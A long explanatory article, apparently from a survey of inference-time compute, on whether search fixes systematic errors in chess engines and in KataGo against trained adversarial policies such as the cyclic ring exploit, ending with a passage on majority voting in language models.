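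The error can keep White from winning. A few moves earlier, White can take Black's queen with a knight, and every top engine of the time chose to. But this capture lets Black build the fortress. White can win instead by ignoring the queen and slowly bringing the king and knight round to capture a pawn.

Guid and Bratko proposed treating a constant value as a warning that a position may not be won. In a won position, the value should rise with depth as the search gets closer to mate or a gain of material. They tested the engines Rybka and Houdini on twelve fortresses, and in each one the values hardly changed beyond a certain depth.

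A constant value doesn't prove that a position is a fortress. In another position, Rybka's values for its preferred moves also stayed constant up to 20 plies, but White could win by sacrificing two of the three remaining pawns. Rybka did not recommend the first sacrifice even at depth 30. When Guid and Bratko made it calculate an exact value for every legal move, which takes much longer, it ranked the first sacrifice highest at depth 17.

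Modern engines still misjudge some fortresses. The Spectator describes a game from April 2025 in which Stockfish's evaluation showed an almost certain win until Leela sacrificed its queen to set up a fortress. The following month, Blass posted a position in *a bug in stockfish?* in which Black has an extra rook but apparently no way through a wall of locked pawns. Stockfish still put Black about two pawns ahead after 3.4 billion nodes. A bug may be partly responsible, because the search got stuck at depth 13 and one user reported that version 16 did not have this problem.

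Leela's search ran normally and put Black exactly one pawn ahead at both 44 million and 123 million nodes. When another forum member had Leela play the position against Stockfish, Leela's value stayed between −0.92 and −1.00 for 37 moves. It then rose towards zero as the game approached the 50-move limit, and the game ended in a draw. Crystal 8, another engine, gave a value of −0.03 within about a second.

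## Can a Go engine search its way out of a known exploit?

The chess tests used positions that researchers had picked in advance. Wang and colleagues instead trained programs to steer whole games of Go towards KataGo's mistakes, and found two exploits. The passing exploit, which makes KataGo end the game too early, stopped working once KataGo searched with 32 visits per move. The cyclic exploit makes KataGo lose a large ring of stones, and the program using it still won 36 of 50 games when KataGo searched with ten million visits per move.

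Both results concern the strongest KataGo network that had a reliable rating in 2022. KataGo's developers have since trained newer networks on ring positions.

### How the adversaries trained

KataGo learned Go by playing against itself. Each adversary learned by playing only against KataGo, which did not learn from those games. The adversaries could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights, the numbers it learned in training.

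On its own turns in the search tree, the adversary picks moves with the PUCT rule. On KataGo's turns, it draws a move at random, weighted by KataGo's policy, instead of looking for the best reply as an ordinary engine would. The search therefore finds moves that work against KataGo, even if a beginner could answer them. Drawing from the policy models KataGo exactly when KataGo plays without search, but becomes less accurate as KataGo searches more. In some tests, the researchers used a slower version that runs KataGo's own search on each of KataGo's turns.

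An untrained adversary would lose almost every game against a strong engine and have little to learn from. Training therefore began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to later ones as the adversary started to win. For the cyclic exploit, the researchers then increased KataGo's search in steps, up to 131,072 visits. The adversary itself did best with only 128 to 600 visits, and more did not help. Its network had 6 blocks of layers, compared with 40 in KataGo's. Training the passing adversary took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo's network, and training the cyclic adversary took 14%.

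Neither adversary plays Go well. The cyclic adversary played more than 2,300 games on a public Go server, which ranked it at around 17 kyu, a novice's level.

### How much search makes KataGo superhuman?

An exploit that beats only a weak version of KataGo would prove little, so Wang and colleagues estimated KataGo's strength with different amounts of search. They started from ELF OpenGo, an engine that had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. They then used results between engines to place KataGo on the rating scale used for professionals.

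| KataGo's search | Estimated rating | Comparison with human players |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,738 | Weak professional |
| 8 visits | 3,063 | Among the top 500 |
| 512 visits | 4,500 | More than 600 points above the top player |

"Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" concludes that KataGo is superhuman beyond about 128 visits. This threshold is approximate because it is extrapolated from one search size to another and assumes that ratings are transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, A should beat C by a predictable margin. The adversaries violate this assumption, since they beat KataGo and lose to novices, but it should hold better among ordinary players. The main tests of the cyclic exploit used at least 4,096 visits, far enough above the threshold that an error of a few hundred rating points would not matter.

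### The passing exploit

The passing adversary secures one corner of the board and scatters weak stones over the rest, which KataGo controls. KataGo could easily capture those stones, but it passes before doing so. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game. *Pass attack*, a page on the researchers' website, explains that the adversary wins under the scoring rules because it gets points for its corner, while KataGo gets none for territory that still contains enemy stones.

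Without search, KataGo lost 1,047 of 1,048 games this way. In a separate sample, it passed and lost in 247 of 250 games. After KataGo's last move, its network always put the chance of winning above 99.5% and predicted a win by about 135 points on average. In fact, KataGo was one move away from losing by an average of 86 points.

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argue in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* that the adversary does not beat KataGo under realistic scoring, because a human referee would award these games to KataGo. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo's training included the rules used in these games, and that they configured it to use those rules and turned off its optional features for playing under human conventions. KataGo therefore made a mistake under the rules it was using, although a human opponent could not benefit from it in an ordinary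 match.

A very small search was enough to prevent the mistake. With 8 visits, KataGo lost 15% of games to the standard adversary and 88% to the slower version that simulated KataGo's search exactly. With 16 visits, it lost 8% to the slower version, and with 32 visits neither version could exploit it. This is probably because the mistake shows up after only two plies. If KataGo passes and the adversary passes, the game is over, and the search uses the exact result instead of the network's estimate.

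Some cruder attacks failed in the same way. A program that played random moves near the edge of the board won 45% of its games as White against KataGo without search. With 4 visits, KataGo was hard to beat with any of the simple hand-written attacks the researchers tried.

The passing adversary had trained only against KataGo without search, so these results don't rule out a better passing exploit that would work at 32 visits. The researchers did not look for one, and instead patched KataGo so that it could not pass while it had legal moves outside its own secure territory. The passing adversary then lost all 1,600 test games. When the researchers trained a new adversary against the patched engine, it learned the cyclic exploit.

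### How KataGo loses a ring of stones

The cyclic exploit has three stages. The adversary first builds a small group that KataGo surrounds, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. It then surrounds the ring from outside. Finally, it makes the capture unavoidable before KataGo defends. Meanwhile, it has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game.

*Game analysis*, another page on the researchers' website, follows one game against the patched KataGo with 1,600 visits. The adversary played poor moves from the start, and by move 9 KataGo's estimate of its winning chances was above 90%. On move 20, the adversary began to build a small square group in one quarter of the board. A human player would normally consider this group dead. On move 74, the adversary started using these stones to surround KataGo's ring, and continued for more than 100 moves.

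Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring and won by a huge margin. Several simple moves would have worked, and a player with only a few months' experience might have found one. KataGo played elsewhere. After the adversary's move 189 the ring could no longer escape, and the adversary won by 83.5 points.

In most games that KataGo lost, it estimated its winning chances at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. David Wu, who created KataGo, has suggested that the network may work out how safe a chain is by passing information from stone to stone and adding up liberties along the way. A ring has no ends to stop the count, so the network may go round repeatedly and count the same liberties several times, which would make the ring look very safe.

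The researchers tested whether the ring shape matters by changing the colour of a single stone in a position from a real game. The change broke the ring but did not affect the best moves, the number of liberties or the safety of any group, and it altered the score by at most one point. Yet many versions of KataGo's network gave the two positions very different values. This shows that the ring causes the error, but it does not establish that the network double-counts liberties.

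Averaging can't cancel this error, because the ring stays on the board in nearly every position the search examines. To correct it, the search has to follow a line until the adversary has captured the ring or is about to. The search probably gives those lines few visits, because attacking a group that looks safe seems pointless and the attacking moves may have low priors.

In a game with 4,096 visits, KataGo's estimate swung back and forth before the adversary captured the ring on move 273. It was 91% at move 248, below 1% at move 250, above 99% at move 254, below 1% at move 266, 99% at move 268 and below 1% at move 272. The swings came during a ko, a fight over a single point in which a player must play elsewhere before recapturing. The extra moves may have pushed the capture in and out of the search's reach.

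The adversary's estimates changed more slowly and were less extreme. A small network can therefore learn to judge these games better than KataGo did. This suggests the problem comes from what KataGo's network had learned rather than from a basic limit of neural networks.

### Win rates from no search to ten million visits

The table shows the cyclic adversary's results against KataGo without the patch, with exact 95% confidence intervals calculated from the number of games.

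| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% | 99.6–100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% | 96.1–98.2% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% | 69–91% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% | 58–84% |

The patch made little difference. With it, KataGo lost 95.7% of 1,052 games at 4,096 visits.

More search helped KataGo, since the fall in the attacker's win rate from 97.3% to 82% is too large to be chance. The further fall to 72% could easily be chance, because it is a difference of only five games out of 50. At ten million visits, the attacker's true win rate could be as low as 58% or as high as 84%. Even at 58%, a novice-level program would win more often than it lost against an engine far stronger than any human.

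The two largest searches also ran on several threads at once, 10 for one million visits and 1,024 for ten million. With the same number of visits, more threads tend to make an engine weaker, because simultaneous passes can't use each other's results. The engine might therefore have won a few more games if its ten million visits had run one after another, but the researchers needed the threads to finish the games in a reasonable time.

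A rough extrapolation shows how much search KataGo might need to overcome the exploit. The adversary won 36 games for each one it lost at 4,096 visits, 4.6 at one million and 2.6 at ten million. If these odds kept falling by the same average proportion with each tenfold increase in visits, KataGo would win half the games at about 160 million visits and nine in ten at about 100 billion. Ten million visits already take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, so 100 billion would take more than a year per move. Two of the three win rates come from few games, so the true figures could be many times larger or smaller. The estimates also assume that nobody trains the adversary further.

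### Searching the decisive positions again

A win rate combines many decisions, so Wang and colleagues also tested single positions. An expert player on the team chose ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits. In each game, the player found the last position from which KataGo could still win and checked that it had clearly right and clearly wrong moves. The team then gave KataGo more visits and recorded whether it ranked a right move first. They did the same for six positions in which the ring was captured only three moves after KataGo's last chance to win.

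| Visits | Right move first, ten lost positions | Right move first, six positions three moves from capture |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 5 |

The improvement is large but not perfectly steady. In one of the ten positions, KataGo chose a right move at 50,000 visits, an inconclusive one at 100,000 and a right one again at 250,000. An inconclusive move, such as a threat that the opponent has to answer, only postpones the decision. In the last of the six short positions, KataGo was still wrong with one million visits but right with 2.5 million. KataGo can therefore miss a capture only three moves away, even with a search that would make it vastly superhuman in an ordinary game.

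In the main sample, the number of positions without a right answer fell from eight at 5,000 visits to two at 500,000. At that rate, removing nine-tenths of the failures would take about 2,000 times as many visits, compared with about 17 times as many nodes for Leela's larger contradictions on recommended moves. Ten positions are too few for a precise comparison. The sample also makes search look slightly more effective than it is, because it includes only positions where KataGo had failed with 1,600 visits. If some of those failures were due to chance, almost any new search would have corrected them.

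These positions came from an older version of the adversary, which had trained only against searches of up to 256 visits. KataGo did much worse against the final version. The researchers took five random games that this version had won against KataGo with one million visits, found the last position in each where KataGo could still win, and had KataGo search it with one billion visits. KataGo still chose a losing move in all five. At the speed mentioned above, each of those searches would take more than four days on consumer hardware.

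Five positions are too few to show that a billion visits never help, because with no successes in five attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 52%. But search should find the danger most easily at the last chance to win, because that position is closest to the capture. To avoid the trap earlier in the game, KataGo would have had to look even further ahead.

### How the adversary adapted to search

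The final version was harder to beat partly because its traps took more moves to complete. Wang and colleagues sampled 25 games that the older version won against KataGo at 1,600 visits and 25 that the final version won against it at ten million. They counted the moves from KataGo's last chance to win until the fastest possible capture of the ring, including any delaying moves that KataGo actually played. The average was 6.4 moves for the older version and 8.4 for the final one. The count was only three in six of the older version's games, but at least five in all of the final version's.

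This comparison changed both the adversary and KataGo's search, so it can't show how much of the increase came from each. A larger search should defeat the shortest traps, so the traps in the games the adversary still wins would be longer on average. The researchers argue that this effect can't be large because the adversary won about three-quarters of its games against the larger search. But it could be larger than they suggest. If the distances follow a bell curve with the spread measured in the older games, removing the shortest quarter would raise the average by about 1.2 moves, more than half of the observed increase. That is an extreme case, since a real search would not defeat exactly the shortest traps.

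The training history is better evidence that the adversary adapted. About 40% of the way through training, it regularly beat KataGo playing without search by attacking large groups with few liberties. The targeted group was only sometimes a ring, and KataGo could usually save it until just before the capture. This method won almost no games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. The adversary later switched mainly to rings, but it still struggled against search until about 90% of the way through training. Towards the end, it began to make rings that took more moves to capture, and then won consistently against larger searches.

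More search therefore gave the adversary a reason to learn longer traps. The chess tests used a fixed set of positions, which did not change as the engine searched more. This is one reason the steady improvement in those tests is a poor guide to how an engine would do against a determined opponent.

### Why the win rate fell

KataGo may have lost fewer games with more search for reasons other than better judgement of rings. Wang and colleagues list three:

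- The adversary predicts KataGo's moves from its policy alone, and the prediction becomes less accurate as KataGo searches more.
- The adversary trained against at most 131,072 visits, so an engine with one million or ten million is less familiar to it.
- KataGo may form fewer rings when it searches more, even if it judges them no better.

The researchers' other tests show that poor prediction had a considerable effect. KataGo won nine of the 50 games at one million visits. In five of those nine, the adversary reached a winning position but then made a mistake that let the ring escape. The researchers gave it these five positions again and let it simulate KataGo with some search. It found a correct move in two positions when the simulated KataGo used 10 visits, in four with 10,000 and in all five with 100,000. If it had won all five games, its win rate would have been 92% instead of 82%.

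Simulating 100 visits for each of the adversary's own 600 would have corrected three of the five mistakes. This would add about 60,000 visits per move, far fewer than KataGo's one million. The measured win rates therefore understate how exploitable KataGo was, even by an opponent that searched much less.

It's harder to say how much unfamiliarity mattered. The adversary's late improvement against larger searches suggests that longer training against one million visits would have raised its win rate further. But the computation needed to generate a training game grows roughly in proportion to KataGo's visits, so this training would have required a lot of computation. The cyclic adversary had already used 14% as much computation as was used to train KataGo's network, while playing less than 2% as many games.

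Some evidence counts against the third explanation, at least for small searches. In each of ten games that KataGo won with 1,600 visits, it formed a ring or a ring with one stone missing. In four, the adversary failed to capture the ring when it could have done so at once or on its next turn. In the other six, KataGo broke out, often with moves that a player with a large lead might make anyway. KataGo was therefore not avoiding rings, but its wins don't prove that its search had detected the danger.

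The position tests avoid most of these problems because they keep the position the same and change only KataGo's search. They support the researchers' conclusion that search makes KataGo more robust but can't make it fully robust by itself. KataGo failed in all five of the hardest positions even with a billion visits, so the researchers expect that search alone could fix the weakness only with revolutionary progress in hardware.

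### Other engines with the same weakness

The cyclic adversary did much worse against engines it had not trained against. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (a Go engine separate from Leela Chess Zero) with 40,000 visits, and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo with 80,000. The adversary was still predicting KataGo's moves, so its opponents kept playing moves it had not predicted. The low win rates therefore may not mean that the other engines judge rings better.

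After studying the adversary's games, the team's expert player beat both KataGo and Leela Zero without help from a computer, even though each engine used 100,000 visits. The same player won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program that was then the strongest on the public server. The player even beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost certainly beat anyone. Other players later used rings to beat several more engines, including ELF OpenGo. The exploit is therefore a general plan that players can adapt to different opponents, and a search that blocks one sequence of moves leaves many others.

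Before the cyclic exploit was known, researchers at DeepMind had found that another strong Go engine, AlphaZero, was exploitable even with search. In *Approximate Exploitability* (2022), Timbers, Bard and colleagues trained programs to beat two versions of AlphaZero that used 800 visits per move. In a method similar to Wang and colleagues', the exploiting program ran its own search and assumed that AlphaZero would choose moves from its policy.

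After training directly against 800 visits, the program won about 20% of games against one version and 40% against the other. The version that lost 40% won about three-quarters of the games between the two, so, as with Stockfish's evaluators, the stronger version was not the more reliable one.

Timbers and colleagues then trained the program in stages against AlphaZero with 1, 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 visits. They report that the result improved to around 90%. According to Wang and colleagues' reading of the Timbers graph, the program won 90% of games against AlphaZero without search and 65% against 800 visits. Search again reduced AlphaZero's losses but did not prevent most of them. The difference between 20% or 40% and 65% also shows how much a measured win rate depends on the adversary's training.

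Nobody outside DeepMind can test this version of AlphaZero, and it has never played KataGo or a human. Wang and colleagues' estimates of AlphaZero's strength with 800 visits range from about the level of the world's top 300 players to slightly superhuman. KataGo's losses at 4,096 visits and above are therefore stronger evidence than this AlphaZero's results that a clearly superhuman engine can still be exploitable.

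Lan and colleagues searched for positions in which KataGo chose a losing move or badly misjudged its winning chances, rather than for a way of playing that beats it. They took positions from 19 games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself and added one or two stones that did not affect who was winning. With up to 25 visits, KataGo chose a losing move in at least one altered position from every game. With 50 visits, it did so in 68% of the games. The share of games with an altered position in which KataGo badly misjudged its winning chances fell from 100% without search to 58% with 50 visits.

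In one example, KataGo failed to capture a large group because the added stones had lowered the capturing move's prior so much that a 50-visit search missed the move. Lan and colleagues also found that the network relied too heavily on the most recent move. When they averaged its policy over two versions of the same position with different last moves, their attack succeeded less often, even without search.

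KataGo misjudges these positions, but they are not exploits in the sense used for the adversaries. Wang and colleagues point out that an opponent who could place stones for both players would have easier ways to win. Lan and colleagues also used fifty visits, which is below Wang and colleagues' threshold for superhuman play, and did not test whether the errors survive larger searches.

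## Does search help more after the engine is retrained?

Retraining on ring positions protected KataGo from the original cyclic adversary, even with almost no search. But new adversaries soon beat the retrained networks, and adding search improved KataGo's defense against the best of them about as slowly as it had before retraining. Other new exploits worked only when the engine searched little, so the benefit of search depends on the attack as well as the engine.

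### Ring positions in KataGo's training

In mid-December 2022, David Wu changed KataGo's training so that about 0.08% of its games against itself started from positions where the cyclic exploit was already under way. Wu picked these positions by hand from the adversary's games and added contrasting versions, such as the same ring with more or fewer liberties. When online players found other kinds of ring, Wu added those too, and the share of games that started from such positions grew to a few tenths of a percent.

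The learning took months. A network trained this way first learns to judge positions just before the capture, and only then can it learn from them to judge earlier ones. A post in the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* predicted that the learning would have to "propagate backward" through successive networks.

Wang and colleagues tested networks from before and after the training change against their original adversary. The last network before the change lost all 50 games with 200 visits. The May 2023 network lost 118 of 2,000 games without search, none of 50 with 32 visits, and none of 400 with 1,600 visits. The 2022 network had lost most of its games even with ten million visits, so a small change in training helped more against this adversary than any practical amount of search.

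### New adversaries beat the retrained networks

Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further against the retrained networks. This took 1,155 GPU-days (days of work by one V100 graphics processor), about half as much as the original training. The adversary still won by capturing rings, but it had become more specialised. Its win rate against the 2022 network fell from 97% to 56%.

In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues attacked two later KataGo networks and two engines of their own. The table combines their results with those of Wang and colleagues. Every adversary searched 600 visits per move. A dash means the researchers reported no exact figure.

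| Engine | Adversary | Wins at 512 visits | Wins at 4,096 visits | Wins at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | – | 47% | 17.5% (at 100,000) |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Continuous" cyclic | – | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% | – | – |
| KataGo, May 2024 | "Big" cyclic | – | 75% | 56% |
| Engine after nine defence rounds | Ninth-round cyclic | – | 59% | 42% |
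| Engine after nine defence rounds | "Atari" cyclic | 81% | 4% | – |
| Engine after nine defence rounds | "Stalling" cyclic | 91% | 5% | – |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | – | – | 78% |

All these engines except the vision transformer had trained on ring positions. The two later KataGo networks play at a superhuman level from about 64 visits, so even the smallest searches in the table are well above that threshold.

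The adversaries' win rate at 4,096 visits may have risen from 47% to 75% because the later ones built on earlier training, rather than because KataGo became easier to exploit. Wang and colleagues stopped training their adversary in 2023 because of a conference deadline, when its win rate was still rising, and the later adversaries started from that one. The 17.5% is imprecise because it comes from 7 wins in 40 games, which is compatible with a true rate between about 7% and 33%.

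In February 2024, Wu added positions from the continuous and gift adversaries to KataGo's training. The continuous adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3% against the May 2024 network, and the gift adversary lost all 200 test games at 512 visits. But Tseng and colleagues trained the 2023 adversary for only 293 more GPU-days to beat the new network. They called the new adversary "big" because it makes KataGo form a larger, longer ring.

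The big adversary also won 35% of its games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits. The continuous adversary had won 27%, even though it had trained specifically against that network and for much longer. The December network was therefore more exploitable than the 27% win rate had indicated.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers had to protect its ordinary playing strength, so they used few ring positions. Tseng and colleagues gave defence a higher priority. Starting from the 2022 network and the original adversary, they repeated two steps nine times:

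1. They trained the engine until its win rate against the latest adversary stopped rising. It played 18% of its games against that adversary and the rest against itself.
2. They froze the engine and trained the adversary to beat it, starting with very small searches in the later rounds and increasing them as the adversary improved.

The nine defence steps together took 282 GPU-days, compared with 5,114 for the attack steps. The engine quickly reached a win rate above 95% against each adversary at 256 visits, though it rarely reached 100%. The final engine was about 107 Elo points weaker than the 2022 network at 4,096 visits, but still far stronger than any human.

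For several rounds the engine also seemed to become harder to attack. In rounds five to eight, the adversaries used up their training budget without progressing beyond searches of 64 visits. The researchers then trained the ninth adversary for longer, against searches of up to 512 visits, and it won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits. It also beat every earlier version of the engine at 4,096 visits, including those that had seemed robust. The adversaries from rounds five, six and eight, which had done worst against their engines, had probably got stuck on poor variants of the exploit.

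All nine adversaries captured rings, but the rings differed in size, position and the stones inside them. The engine learned each variant without learning what they had in common, whereas a person who can defend against one variant can defend against them all, usually by capturing the stones inside the ring in time.

Two more adversaries played the final engine without having trained against its earlier versions. The atari adversary leaves many of its own stones in atari, where the opponent can capture them at once. The stalling adversary begins by passing several times. Each won most of its games when the engine used 512 visits and almost none when it used 4,096. However, the ninth-round adversary won 59% of its games against the same engine at 4,096 visits, so a moderate search did not protect the retrained engine from every adversary.

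### The gift exploit

The gift adversary found a weakness that doesn't involve rings. It gets KataGo to offer two stones for capture, apparently so that KataGo can take one stone back. But taking it back would repeat an earlier board position, which the rules forbid. Capturing the two stones also rescues a group of the adversary's stones that was effectively dead.

KataGo had no reason to make the gift. Its network receives the forbidden moves as part of its input, and the exchange would not have helped KataGo even if the recapture had been legal. *Positional adversarial training*, a page on the researchers' website, describes a game in which KataGo's estimated chance of winning was 98% by move 24. KataGo made a fatal gift on move 344, and the adversary's group was safe three moves later. A second gift on move 366 decided the game.

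This exploit won 91% of games at 512 visits, but its win rate fell sharply above about 1,024 visits. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, reproduced it when KataGo played without search but failed in several attempts at 256 and 512 visits.

### Why some exploits fade with search

The gift exploit works only if KataGo searches the area around the gift enough to rate the move highly, but not enough to see what follows. These requirements conflict. If there are valuable moves elsewhere, KataGo plays those instead. If there are none, its search predicts that the adversary will take the stones, follows that line, and finds the disaster within a few moves. Tseng and colleagues suggest that the adversary has to balance how much KataGo searches each part of the board, and that larger searches require a more precise balance than the adversary can achieve.

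A cyclic exploit is easier when KataGo searches less near the ring. The adversary can also lengthen the trap, as the original adversary learned to do, for example by giving its surrounding stones more liberties. In sample games at 65,536 visits, the continuous adversary captured the ring seven moves after KataGo's last chance to save it, and the big adversary captured it 35 moves after. These counts include delaying moves, so the fastest capture may have taken fewer moves.

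The atari exploit is a cyclic exploit with a short trap. The adversary threatens to cut the ring at a weak point, KataGo connects its stones there, and the connection uses up the ring's last spare liberty. In the sample game on the *Iterated adversarial training* web page, KataGo made its fatal mistake on move 222 and the adversary captured the ring on move 223. Understandably, a search of 4,096 visits usually prevents this, but it is harder to explain why 512 visits usually don't. A commenter in the discussion *Beyond the Board Exploring AI Robustness Through Go* suggested that the network rates the damaging line so low that the search reaches it only after many visits.

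Trap length doesn't explain everything. The stalling adversary waited more than 100 moves in its sample game to capture a ring that was already lost, yet it did no better than the atari adversary at 4,096 visits. A quicker capture may have been possible, but nobody has published the minimum number of moves these newer exploits need to make a capture.

The adversaries' training may matter too. The continuous and ninth-round adversaries started from versions that could already beat an engine using a large search, while the gift and atari adversaries started from an early version that could beat only an engine without search. Tseng and colleagues suspect that this early start led those two towards fragile exploits. That wouldn't explain the stalling adversary either, which started from the finished original adversary and still failed at 4,096 visits.

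Human players can also beat the engine when it searches more. Using the continuous adversary's method, Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December 2023 network at 512 visits. In the winning game, the decisive threat against the ring also threatened to capture other valuable stones. KataGo may have focused its search on those stones and overlooked the ring. It still misplayed the critical position when given 4,096 visits. Pelrine then copied the big adversary's method and beat the same network at 4,096 visits on the third attempt.

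### Measuring the benefit of search

Tseng and colleagues propose measuring how much search helps by what they call inference-compute robustness. For a single adversary, this is how fast an engine's win rate rises as it uses more computation per move. For a set of possible adversaries, it is the slowest of these rates, because an attacker can choose the exploit that search does least to prevent.

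The table gives rough estimates, calculated from the published win rates, of how much an adversary's odds fall on average when the engine searches ten times as many visits. The odds are the adversary's wins divided by its losses.

| Engine and adversary | Range of visits | Odds divided by |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, original cyclic | 4,096 to 10 million | 2.2 |
| KataGo May 2023, retrained cyclic | 4,096 to 100,000 | 2.8 |
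| KataGo December 2023, continuous | 4,096 to 65,536 | 3.8 |
| KataGo May 2024, big | 4,096 to 65,536 | 2.0 |
| Nine-round engine, ninth-round cyclic | 4,096 to 65,536 | 1.8 |
| Nine-round engine, atari | 512 to 4,096 | about 170 |
| Nine-round engine, stalling | 512 to 4,096 | more than 300 |

Only the 1.8 counts towards the overall measure for the nine-round engine, despite the impressive figures in the last two rows. For the cyclic exploits that survive large searches, some figures after retraining are above the earlier 2.2 and others are below it, so there is no clear sign that retraining made search work faster against them. Each figure comes from only two win rates, and the small sample for May 2023 alone would allow a figure anywhere from about 1.5 to 6.

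The rate of improvement alone can mislead, because an engine that already wins every game can't improve and so has a rate of zero. Tseng and colleagues therefore compare each adversary with a standard opponent, a copy of the engine that always searches with 512 visits. If an engine needs more search to beat an adversary that plays Go badly than to beat this copy, extra search does little to fix the weakness.

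None of the defended engines passed this test against its strongest adversary. Rating estimates for the 2022 network imply that a copy with 512 visits would win about 3% of games against one with 4,096. The atari adversary won 4% against the nine-round engine, which is close to that estimate, but the ninth-round adversary won 59%.

### A different kind of network

KataGo and the other engines known to misjudge rings all used convolutional networks, which build up a representation of the board from small neighbourhoods. Wu had suggested that this local processing might be the cause. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly, so Tseng and colleagues used one in a Go engine that they trained entirely on games against itself.

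The engine reached roughly the level of top professionals with 32,768 visits and won two of three games against professional players. Without further training, the original cyclic adversary beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After 409 GPU-days of further training, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits, where the researchers estimate the engine is slightly superhuman. Pelrine also beat it with a ring at that setting.

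The result shows that this weakness is not limited to convolutional networks. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, because an engine that only plays opponents like itself rarely has to defend a ring. Their transformer had only 16 layers, though, and they accept that a much deeper one might do better.

In one test on an 11-by-11 board, more search corrected this engine's misjudgment of a ring position that Black was winning. With 512 visits, the engine gave White an average winning chance of 79.9%, but only 1.7% when the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring. With 2,048 visits, it also judged the intact ring correctly, giving White 6.5%. The search can presumably reach the capture soon enough on a small board, whereas an adversary has room to delay it on a full board.

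### Can training replace search?

Training and search are partly interchangeable as ways to raise ordinary playing strength. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained AlphaZero-style programs to play Hex and found that a program with ten times as much training could reach the same strength with about a fifteenth of the search. Jones measured average strength against other programs of the same kind, none of which was designed to exploit a particular weakness.

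More ordinary training doesn't protect an engine from the cyclic exploit. The last KataGo network before the change in December 2022 had trained for longer than the earlier 2022 network, yet it lost every test game at 200 visits. Tseng and colleagues also found that their transformer became more vulnerable to the original adversary as it became stronger during training.

Training on ring positions can replace a lot of search. At the rate in the table, the May 2024 network would need about 170 million visits per move to win nine games in ten against the big adversary. A similar extrapolation gave about 100 billion for the 2022 network against the original adversary. Both estimates are very rough, and the big adversary's win rate was still rising when its training stopped. If they are roughly right, retraining cut the search needed by a factor of several hundred. It did this by lowering the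 adversary's win rate at every search size, while each further increase in search helped no more than before. Searching 170 million visits would still take most of a day per move on consumer hardware.

A retrained engine still needs some search. In the nine-round experiment, the engine often lost to the adversary it had just trained against when it searched with only 4 visits, but usually won with 16. The retrained network probably detects the danger a few moves earlier, so even a small search can reach a position that the network evaluates correctly. This would also explain why a new variant of the ring undoes so much of the defence. If the network evaluates the new shape incorrectly until just before the capture, the search again has to look ahead almost all the way to the capture.

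The nine-round totals make the defender's position look better than it is, because the defender has to prepare for every variant, including those nobody has found, while the attacker needs only one that works. Tseng and colleagues suggest two ways to help the defender: more efficient methods of finding attacks, so that an engine can train against many more of them, and training methods that generalise better from the attacks it has seen.

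### KataGo since 2024

KataGo has changed considerably since these tests. Its news page lists a strong new network from March 2026, which an outside contributor trained mostly on the project's public data, using a new optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a network's weights). That data includes games from ring positions, so the network probably learned some of the defence. The project also released a transformer network in 2026. AI Sensei, a company that uses the transformer to analyse customers' games, reports that it misreads complicated fights less often with the same number of playouts, but doesn't mention rings.

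No published study appears to have trained new adversaries against any KataGo network released after May 2024. The newer networks may handle the known rings well, as each retrained network did. Whether they can resist a new variant is unknown, and the earlier experiment gives little reason to expect a transformer alone to be enough. *ResTNet* (2024), cited by Tseng and colleagues, tested a network combining convolutional and transformer layers. The combined network was stronger and more robust than a convolutional network of similar size, but it still misjudged some ring positions.

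There is less evidence of this kind for chess. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tests chess models against adversaries that choose moves to make them fail. Models trained to predict a whole distribution of possible moves lasted longer before failing than those trained only to predict the next move, in some cases nearly three times as long. But these models generate moves without searching, so the results can't show whether an adversary could steer Leela or Stockfish into a losing mistake, or how much search would prevent it.

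## Does sampling more answers fix a language model's systematic errors?

A language model picks each piece of its answer partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. The two simplest ways to use inference-time compute, the computation done while answering, are to draw many answers and return the most common one (voting), or to draw many and let a checker select one. Voting makes a model more consistent, but when the model gives a particular wrong answer more often than the right one, voting returns the wrong answer more consistently. A checker can select a right answer even when it is rare, but only as reliably as it can tell right answers from wrong ones.

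### A vote on a hundred questions

Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions. It is right 70% of the time on 70 of them and 30% of the time on the other 30. The table shows the average results when the model answers each question several times and returns the majority answer. The last column shows how often two separate runs of this procedure agree.

| Answers per question | Right among the 70 | Right among the 30 | Accuracy | Agreement between runs |
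|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 9 | 58% | 58% |
| 5 | 58.6 | 4.9 | 63% | 73% |
| 25 | 68.8 | 0.5 | 69% | 97% |
| 101 | 70 | 0 | 70% | nearly 100% |

Voting over 25 answers cuts disagreement between runs from 42% to about 3%, but the error rate falls only from 42% to 31%. Someone who measured only consistency would think the errors had almost disappeared. Single answers were right by luck on nine of the 30 hard questions. Voting removes these lucky answers along with the unlucky errors on the other 70, so accuracy never exceeds 70%, however many answers the model gives.

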